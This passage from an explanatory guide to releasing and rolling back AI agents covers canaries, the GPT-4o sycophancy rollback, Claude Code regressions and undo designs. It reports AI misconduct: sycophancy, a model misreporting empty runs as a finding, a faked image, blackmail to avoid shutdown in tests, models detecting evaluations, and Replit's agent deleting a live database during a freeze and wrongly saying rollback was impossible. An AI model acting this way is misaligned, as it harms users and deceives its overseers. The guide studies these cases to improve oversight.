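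In one comparison, which resembles release 15, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and the agent stopped looking up customers' data before answering. GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction for that step, which GPT-4.1 had inferred. Adding one line to the prompt restored the lookup, and the GPT-5 variant then did better with live customers too.

Across the variants, fewer failures in offline tests were associated with higher satisfaction in live use. This is encouraging evidence for test suites, but the variants were all successive versions of one agent. The 37-point gain was measured against a baseline that could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff, so it mostly reflects the value of adding tools and instructions. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many cases each stage involved, how long it lasted or how often an agent took a wrong action. The results are stronger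 evidence that canaries help teams choose a better agent than that they help catch a harmful one.

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that Roblox, a gaming platform, ran a new language model for its search engine in shadow for a week, then assigned 10% of users to it and 10% to the old system for four days. The test detected a 0.34% rise in games played from search, a far smaller effect than the shop could find. But the model only rewrites search queries, so its worst mistake is a poor list of games. Vendors are starting to sell such comparisons for agents. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a product that compares agent versions on live traffic.

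### What canaries miss

Some outcomes are known only weeks after the agent acts. A customer whose refund was refused may complain only when her card statement comes, and a returned chair may take two weeks to reach the warehouse. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work, which for the shop means until the consequences of a case are known. If complaints take up to 30 days, the full results of a 16-day canary that starts on 5 December arrive around 19 January, three days before the control's model is retired. The shop can watch for earlier signs, such as a customer writing again within a week, but these can mislead. A customer who receives $80 for a $40 lamp is unlikely to complain, so overpayments could make the complaint rate look better.

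Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its score by transferring difficult or frustrated customers to staff and keeping the easy ones. A live comparison can also miss some harms altogether. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively, even though they had seemed to prefer it. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If a tenth of the shop's customers write in Spanish, the canary gets ten such cases a day and would need 160 days to detect a doubling of wrong refunds among them.

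Shared state can make the control group misleading. If both releases read the same long-term memory, release 15 may record that a customer never needs to send photographs, and release 14 will act on that note if the shop later moves her back. Both releases also transfer cases to the same staff. If release 15 transfers twice as many, customers on both releases wait longer, so comparing their waiting times shows little difference. Giving each release its own memory solves the first problem. For the second, the shop should count transfers as well as waiting times.

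Whether a canary release reveals a rare, severe failure is mostly a matter of luck. A failure that occurs in one case in 10,000 has about a 15% chance of appearing in 1,600 canary cases. After full release, it would occur about every five days. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take 30,000 cases without the failure, or 300 days at 5% of traffic.

### Testing on customers

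The customers in a canary did not choose to try an unproven agent. The usual defence is that a full release would expose more of them. This is plainly right for severe faults. If release 15 got 20% of refunds wrong, a 5% canary would cause 19 extra mistakes a day, and a full release would cause 380. The defence is weaker for mild faults, because about the same number of people are harmed before the shop has enough evidence, whatever share it exposes. It is stronger when the shop is slow to review cases and act. If that takes three days, a doubling of wrong refunds would cause three extra mistakes in the canary and 60 in a full release.

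The reply also depends on the shop having already done the testing it could do without customers. If an hour of simulated timeouts would have revealed the double refund, letting customers find it is hard to justify. Limiting the number of people harmed also doesn't help the customer who was refused her $40, so the shop should go back through the canary's cases and pay anyone it underpaid.

The law has few rules specific to canary releases. A customer's right to a refund doesn't depend on which version handles her case. In the United States, the Common Rule on research with human subjects covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it normally doesn't apply to a shop comparing two versions of its own software. In the European Union, data-protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine if they have legal or similarly significant effects. This restriction applies equally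 to the old and new versions, and matters more for lending than for retail. Nubank's agents make no irrevocable decisions about credit, and its customers can contest the outcome.

For agents that change records or trigger other actions, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution. The shop could let release 15 talk to its 100 customers a day but have a person approve each refund before it is paid. At three minutes a case, this would take at most five hours a day, and each rejected refund would count as a mistake without harming anyone. But these customers would wait longer for refunds than those on release 14, so the shop could compare satisfaction fairly only if it delayed refunds on release 14 too.

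## Why have releases that passed their checks still gone wrong?

Large AI companies run test suites, have staff try each new version and compare versions on a small share of users, but they still release versions they later have to withdraw. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each published a detailed account of how this happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had when it approved the update.

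OpenAI had tested the model on prepared questions about mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and had run safety evaluations, which mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Staff who design the model's behaviour had spent time talking to it, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users in a live comparison, or A/B test. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

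The prepared tests generally gave good results, and users in the live comparison seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the approval process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the model.

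The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

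OpenAI traced the fault to several training changes combined in one update. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separates their effects.

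OpenAI then promised to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour at each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the live comparison looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It also planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early and publish each update's known limitations.

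Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and the live comparison overrule the testers, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about a release that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all releases, giving them a veto would block many good ones. But a vague doubt is a good reason to write a new test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and run twenty similar conversations through both versions. This would probably have revealed the fault, since it was obvious within two days of full release.

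### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all outside the model and in parts that a company building its own agent would control.

| Change | Part of the release | Went live | Repaired | Days live |
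|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning | Orchestration code | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on length of text | Prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company changed it back to high. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal tests caught none of the three problems, including this one. That is too harsh in this case, because the tests did show a loss of quality.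 Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session's history, so the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Resuming a session after an hour without activity cost more because the provider's servers no longer held the history ready for reuse. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

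Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave two models the faulty code and related code to review, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug was visible in the code, so even for the parts of an agent that can be read, a completed review does not prove that the code is correct.

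The third change was a line in the prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 is wordy, and several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. InfoQ cites a user who still found instructions to be brief in the prompt afterwards. Customers cannot easily check this unless the provider publishes each version of its prompt.

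This closely resembles release 15, in which the shop swaps the model and tells it to settle a case in one reply where possible. Both instructions concern the length of an exchange, but they can also affect the quality of the work. A programming agent told to use fewer words may explain less of what it is doing, and a refund agent told to settle a case in one reply may not ask which item was broken.

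Users noticed the problems first, and Anthropic credits their reports, especially those with examples it could reproduce. Some of the best outside evidence came from trajectories. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found. The shop could track a similar measure, such as the share of refunds that follow an order lookup, without waiting for a customer to complain.

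Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public build. Changes that might lower quality to gain something else will get a longer trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout. These controls closely match the faults, but the company has not yet published evidence of how many regressions they catch.

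### Properties that nobody measured

None of OpenAI's tests measured the sycophancy, so running them more times would not have caught it reliably. The shop's tests could easily have the same gap. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the undamaged chair, the agent refuses, and she insists twice more. A slightly more agreeable model might give in, but it would still pass the scenarios about broken lamps, timeouts and gift cards.

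Reviewers can find such gaps by checking, for each line of the written policy, which test scenario would fail if the agent broke that line. OpenAI could have done this with its Model Spec and would have found that it had no test for sycophancy. This method won't reveal a property that nobody has written down.

A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for what an organisation wants. User approval is a common proxy, and it fails when people like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

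The live comparison was a weak check on this mistake because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also partly trained the update on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in both training and the live comparison. Live evidence from real users adds less than it seems to when it measures what the developer optimised for.

This can happen without training a model. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest customer satisfaction. Satisfaction rises when the agent is accurate, but also when it is generous with the shop's money. If accuracy and generosity vary equally across prompts, are unrelated, and follow bell curves, then on average half of the winner's lead comes from generosity. The shop can reduce this effect by using satisfaction to choose the prompt and a different measure to approve it,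 such as a reviewer's count of wrong refunds.

### Changes that interact

Approving changes separately does not establish that they work well together. Each of OpenAI's training changes had looked beneficial on its own, and Anthropic found that its length limit did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Suppose release 14 gets 1% of refunds wrong. Adding only the new line to its prompt raises that to 1.2%, and changing only the model lowers it to 0.8%. If the effects added up, release 15, which makes both changes, would stay at 1%. But if the new model follows the line more literally and stops asking which item was broken, the combined rate could be 3%, and neither separate test would have shown it.

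The shop should therefore test the complete release first. If it fails, the shop can test intermediate versions to find out why. Release 15 changes the model, the temperature and the prompt, which would make eight combinations, but two are impossible because the new model does not accept release 14's temperature of zero. That leaves release 14, release 15 and four versions in between. With ten independent changes there would be up to 1,024 combinations, which is a good reason to release fewer changes at once.

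Testing the complete release does not catch a problem that the tests don't measure. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so its account describes two separate faults: an interaction made the model worse, and the approval process could not detect it.

Another change running at the same time can also hide a fault, as Anthropic's display experiment did. If the shop is trying a new refund screen for staff alongside release 15, the screen might block double refunds that the agent would otherwise have paid. The agent would then start paying them when the trial ends, even though nobody changed it that day.

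### Faults that staff and totals do not show

Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, so their daily use partly tested a different product from the one customers had. The shop could make the same mistake if its staff try release 15 through an internal page with its own prompt or permissions, so they should use the build in the release manifest.

They also need to use it as customers do. An employee testing the agent usually answers its questions within seconds, while a customer may not send her photograph until the next morning. Staff replying that quickly would miss a bug that appears only when a case resumes after an hour, even if they tested the right build for weeks.

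Such a fault is also hard to see in overall figures. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from normal variation in feedback. Its three changes affected different users at different times. Two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was live between 10 and 16 April, so the complaints formed no clear pattern.

Suppose that 100 of the shop's 2,000 daily cases pause overnight, and that a bug raises the rate of wrong refunds among them from 1% to 3%. The shop's total rises from 20 a day to 22. Chance alone moves the total by four or five from day to day, so nobody would notice. The bug would show up only if the shop records which cases paused and somebody thinks to count them separately. The shop should then see about 42 wrong refunds among those cases in two weeks instead of 14.

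A test suite can also miss a drop as small as 3%. If Anthropic's figure meant a fall from 90% to 87%, the shop would need about 1,900 runs of each version to detect it reliably. But Anthropic says it found the drop by using a broader set of evaluations, and does not say that it ran more repeats. More runs help reveal a small drop only if the suite includes the kind of task where it occurs.

### What two published cases can support

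These two cases are a selected sample, because both companies had many vocal users, found a cause and chose to publish it. There is no public account of faults that went unnoticed or were repaired quietly. Companies also rarely announce bad versions that their checks stopped in time.

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that large technology companies pulled several other AI features within days of release that summer. A quick withdrawal does not show what tests a feature had passed, and companies may have pulled a feature that worked as intended because the public disliked it. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is too few to estimate how often its approvals go wrong. The two accounts can therefore show how a fault gets past several checks, but not how likely that is to happen with release 15.

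### Benchmark scores and real work

Model announcements usually include benchmark scores, which the shop may be tempted to treat as evidence for its own release. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to employees.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

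In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models in an earlier round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met only 65% of the criteria on average. An index also combines many abilities into one number, which can hide differences between them, so even a correct overall ranking can be wrong for a particular job. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

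Hong and colleagues give other reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and sometimes become targets for training. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

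Realistic tasks reduce the problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses job tasks that hundreds of experts helped construct, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that it is still a poor guide to when AI can do a whole job. Automated grading can make the problem worse. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. A judge could expose the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, so a model grader that cannot operate the software reliably will miss it. The same report notes that GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

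A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a company can hand over 65% of its work. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. A refund case likewise requires the agent to get the item, the amount, the number of payments and the email all right. If it gets each one right 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it handles only 92% of cases without a fault.

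Epoch's study is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on a specific job. But it covers one organisation's tasks, including research and graphic design, which differ greatly from handling refunds. The shop can't use it to determine which model would be best at customer service, so it needs results from its own cases.

### Improving the score without improving the agent

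A team can also weaken its own test by training a model on cases too similar to those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on many similar dilemmas, then measured how often it misbehaved in the test.

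Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the training text lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the improved score had made the remaining problem harder to detect.

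Another set of examples worked better. In these, the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the test. They produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an older version of the separate audit. Anthropic had already released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

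Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test is meant to represent a much broader problem. This distinction is useful, but the exact figures may not carry over to other models because the experiments used older models and Anthropic's own audits.

The shop can overfit a prompt even though it doesn't train its model. After the $80 refund, somebody might instruct the agent in its prompt never to repeat a refund after a timeout. The agent would then pass the timeout scenario, but it may still refund a customer twice when they write by both chat and email, because the instruction and the scenario cover only double refunds caused by timeouts.

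To detect this, the shop can keep a quarter of its scenarios hidden from the people who write the prompt. If release 15 passes 98% of the visible scenarios and 90% of the hidden ones, and the two groups are equally difficult, the lower figure is the better estimate of how it will do on new scenarios. Each time the team reads failures in the hidden group and edits the prompt to fix them, those scenarios become part of the visible group, and the shop needs new hidden ones.

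### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on an agent acting the same way in a test as it does with customers. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers that six models compute internally while processing a prompt. In every model, a simple classifier could use these numbers to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the difference is present inside the models, but not that it changes how they act.

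*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether a model's sense of being tested affects its behaviour. In some experiments, researchers altered this internal sense and the model's safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction varied between models. In other experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers.

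Reading trajectories for remarks about being tested is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether they had been in a test. The detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. When a prompt reminded it of its assigned identity, it added the sign to nearly all questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam and to about 15% of ordinary conversations. Existing methods for reading a model's internal activity could not reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign appeared in almost none of the agent tasks, but this is not very reassuring, because it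 remained rare there even when the prompt stated outright that the model was being evaluated. The training may not have carried over to tasks with tools.

The shop can at least avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User or an order numbered 12345. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in the suite and in the canary. Suppose release 15 asks for a photograph in 30% of broken-item cases in the suite but only 10% in the canary. Either the scenarios differ from real cases or the agent behaves differently in the simulated environment. To tell which, the shop could run the opening messages of 100 broken-item cases from the canary through the simulator, with the names changed. If the agent asks for a photograph in about ten of them, the scenarios need revising. If it asks in about thirty, something in the test environment is changing what the agent does.

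## What can be undone after a bad release?

Suppose release 15 passes its tests and its canary, and the shop gives it to every customer on Monday morning. On Wednesday morning, reviewers find that wrong refunds have risen from 1% of cases to 3%, and the shop decides to roll back. By then the agent has handled 4,000 cases and got about 120 refunds wrong, 80 more than release 14 would have.

"Rollback" can mean three jobs here. The shop has to restore release 14's configuration, clean up what release 15 left in the agent's memory and in open cases, and correct the refunds and emails that customers have already received. Restoring the configuration may take minutes, but correcting refunds can take weeks, and the shop can't take back an email that a customer has read.

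### Restoring the old configuration

AWS advises companies to be able to restore a known-good configuration in under five minutes. A person can start the rollback, or an alarm can start it when a quality measure crosses a set limit. AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter, because a procedure written six months ago and never run may not work. Five minutes is a target, not a measured result, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

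The shop's agent handles about seven cases in five minutes, so a faster switch would prevent very few wrong refunds. Noticing the fault a day earlier would have prevented about 40. Even a perfect five-minute restoration affects only later customers and does not reverse the 120 wrong refunds already made.

The switch also works only if everything that release 14 needs still exists. The shop has to restore the whole manifest, because the old prompt with the new model is a different release. The provider retires the old model on 22 January, so the shop should have a tested replacement for release 14 on another model before then.

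Changes to data formats can also prevent a rollback. If developers renamed a column in the order database for release 15, release 14's lookup tool will fail. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) recommends adding the new format before removing the old one and keeping both working for a while. The essay cites an eight-and-a-half-hour outage at Microsoft's Azure Front Door in October 2025. Microsoft had a staged rollout and a known-good snapshot, but no test that covered the old and new versions of its control system together.

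A rollback trigger should use a measure that is available immediately. The refund tool logs every duplicate refund it blocks, and counting these needs no reviewer. Suppose there are normally about 20 a day. If the shop rolls back whenever the daily count reaches 34, chance alone will cause a rollback about once a year. If a bad release doubles the rate, there is about an 85% chance of a rollback on the first day. The trigger would miss refunds for the wrong item, so the shop still needs its reviewers.

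False alarms are acceptable if rolling back takes little time or effort. According to paddo, the payment company Stripe released changes to its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases. Stripe did not publish how many of the rollbacks were unnecessary.

### Cleaning up memory and open cases

Release 14 will act on any bad notes that release 15 left in long-term memory. The shop could restore the whole memory to its state on Monday morning, but that would also erase two days of useful notes.

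*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair. Each record in the agent's memory lists the records it came from. When someone withdraws a false record, the software also withdraws the conclusions drawn from it and sets aside any summaries that used it, so they can be rebuilt from sound records. In the paper's example, a support agent wrongly records that an order qualifies for a refund. Withdrawing that record also removes the customer's profile summary from use. If the agent has already paid the refund, the software can only flag it.

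Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which the repair missed a dependent record. This is strong evidence that the bookkeeping works, but the software can follow only the links it recorded. The shop would have to store every note's release number and source from the start, since it cannot reliably add them after something goes wrong.

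Someone must also decide which release finishes the open cases. Letting each case finish on the release that started it is usually sensible, but after a rollback that would keep release 15 running for days. If release 14 takes over the saved history instead, it inherits release 15's mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that statements in an agent's history can become stale once somebody restores the environment they describe.

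Rewinding the history causes the opposite problem. If the shop returns a case to the moment before a refund, the agent has no record of paying it and may try to pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that a restored memory can look correct even when the agent has duplicated an external action. The shop could restart each open case on release 14 with the customer's own messages and a list of refunds and emails taken directly from the payment and email systems.

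### Which actions can the shop reverse?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded its earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| What release 15 did | Class | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
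| Saved a draft reply in the shop's own system | Reversible | Restore the earlier text |
| Put an email in a queue that has not yet gone out | Reversible | Delete it |
| Paid a refund for the wrong item | Compensable | Ask for the money back, or pay what is missing |
| Sent an email that the customer has read | Irreversible | Send a correction |

An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. In browser tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A refund can also change class. The shop may be able to cancel it until the payment company processes it. After that, reversing it requires a new payment from the customer.

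Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible, but these are draft labels. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions and agreed with the draft label on only 75. For most of the rest, the reviewer chose a class that is harder to undo.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Database engineers dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s. A long transaction can hold resources that shorter ones are waiting for. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short ones, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. If steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensations *C*₃, *C*₂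 and *C*₁, in that order.

Suppose the agent handles the cracked lamp as a saga, and release 15 picks the wrong item:

1. It saves a draft reply. The compensation is to delete the draft.
2. It refunds $90 for the undamaged chair. The compensation is to charge $90.
3. It emails the customer that $90 is on its way. This step has no compensation.
4. It tries to close the case. A check compares the refunded item with the customer's complaint, finds a mismatch and refuses.

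The saga now undoes its steps in reverse order. It can only follow the email with a correction, which leaves the customer with two contradictory messages. It then has to recover the $90, but the shop may need her permission, and she may have already spent the money. Deleting the draft is easy, but the shop still owes her $40 for the lamp.

If the check had come before the email, the agent would have had to reverse only the payment and the draft. A saga should run its checks early and leave any irreversible step until last. Choosing a compensating action is often a business decision. The shop could ask for the $50 difference, or let the customer keep it because a dispute would cost more.

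The shop has to find the wrong refunds before it can compensate anyone. At three minutes a case, reading all 4,000 would take 200 hours. The shop can use the stored trajectories to narrow the search, for example to orders with several items where the agent did not ask which one was broken. If that leaves 500 cases, reading them would take 25 hours, and checking a random sample of the rest would show whether the filter missed many wrong refunds.

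A corrective payment can go through twice after a timeout, as the lamp refund did. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault, in which a server carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. On 12 business workflows, agents succeeded in 84% of runs when nothing failed. With the fault, they succeeded in only 47% of the runs they would otherwise have completed. Simply retrying after an error duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

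One remedy is an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the server can detect the repeat and act only once. On a wire-transfer task, keys raised the success rate under this fault from 65% to 100%. But only three of the 12 services supported the keys, and across all 12 the success rate rose from 43% to 53%, which could be due to chance. The main experiment used two small models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial ones. The shop should confirm that its payment company supports such keys before it sends a batch of corrections.

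### Designing agents whose actions can be undone

GoEX, an early design for agents, is software that runs the actions a language model proposes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than a proposal, so the agent can act first if the person can undo the action. For each call to an outside service, GoEX looks up an undo call in a table or asks the model to write one. It then records whether the undo worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". For databases, it can also leave a change provisional until the user accepts it.

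Patil and colleagues reported no success rates, and a single mistake is expensive if the action is a large payment. Later designs prepare the undo in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out, and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that a compensating step can use them. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

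*CoAgent* (2026) points out that an action can destroy the information needed to reverse it, as when an agent deletes a database. Each of its tools therefore has one part that saves whatever the undo will need, one that performs the action and one that reverses it. External emails and payments have no such undo, and the software holds them until agents with earlier claims have finished.

Delayed commitment means holding an action back until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that performs reversible actions immediately but queues irreversible ones. In a simulated retail customer service test where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks without duplicate or leftover effects. It finished 16 when it instead returned to a saved checkpoint and replayed from there, and no more than two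 with any other method tested.

Emails showed a larger difference from checkpoints. Mohammadi and colleagues cancelled 500 runs that each included an email, which the cancellation should have stopped.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

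Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid runs, so the queue did not block legitimate messages. The last row shows how much the results depend on a person labelling each tool correctly.

These results apply to failures that the software can detect, but a bad release often causes no error. The refund for the undamaged chair goes through normally, so Atomix would let the accompanying email go out. A company can add its own check before the email is sent, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave the company to decide what to check for. Holding every email for ten minutes would not help with a fault that reviewers find two days later.

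Another approach is to save a snapshot of the whole environment in which the agent works. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, a snapshot has to include several things: databases, files, the memory of running programs, caches and the state of the tools. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers made tools fail late in a task, then restored the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn. Agents went on to complete 27 of 30 goals with one variant of this method and 29 of 30 with another. Snapshots suit programming or a simulated shop, where the software controls everything the agent can affect, but restoring a real shop's systems doesn't remove an email from a customer's inbox.

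*Always-On Agents* finds that researchers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never test how often these mechanisms succeed, how much they lose or what they cost.

When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them. The shop's agent has to send emails to do its job, but the shop could allow it to email only the address on the order. The $100 cap similarly limits the loss from each wrong refund made before anyone notices.

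### The Replit database deletion

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database, Fortune (2025) reports. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

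The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and on 19 July he wrote that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Both Fortune and The Register rely mostly on Lemkin's posts, and neither reports that anyone checked whether every record was restored.

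Lemkin could recover the data because earlier versions still existed and he had a way to restore them. The agent was wrong about what could be undone, so a team should check by rehearsing a restoration instead of asking the agent. The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have kept the live data out of the agent's reach even if it ignored the instruction.

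Replit's current documentation shows that a rollback can cover less than a user expects. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, rolling back an app leaves its database unchanged by default, and the user has to restore the production database separately. *Data recovery* says that the user can take the database back 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan, and that this does not restore the code. A newer version of the page adds that a user who restores a backup and then wants the replaced data back needs help from Replit's support staff. It is therefore safer to copy the current database before restoring a backup.

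### When to roll forward

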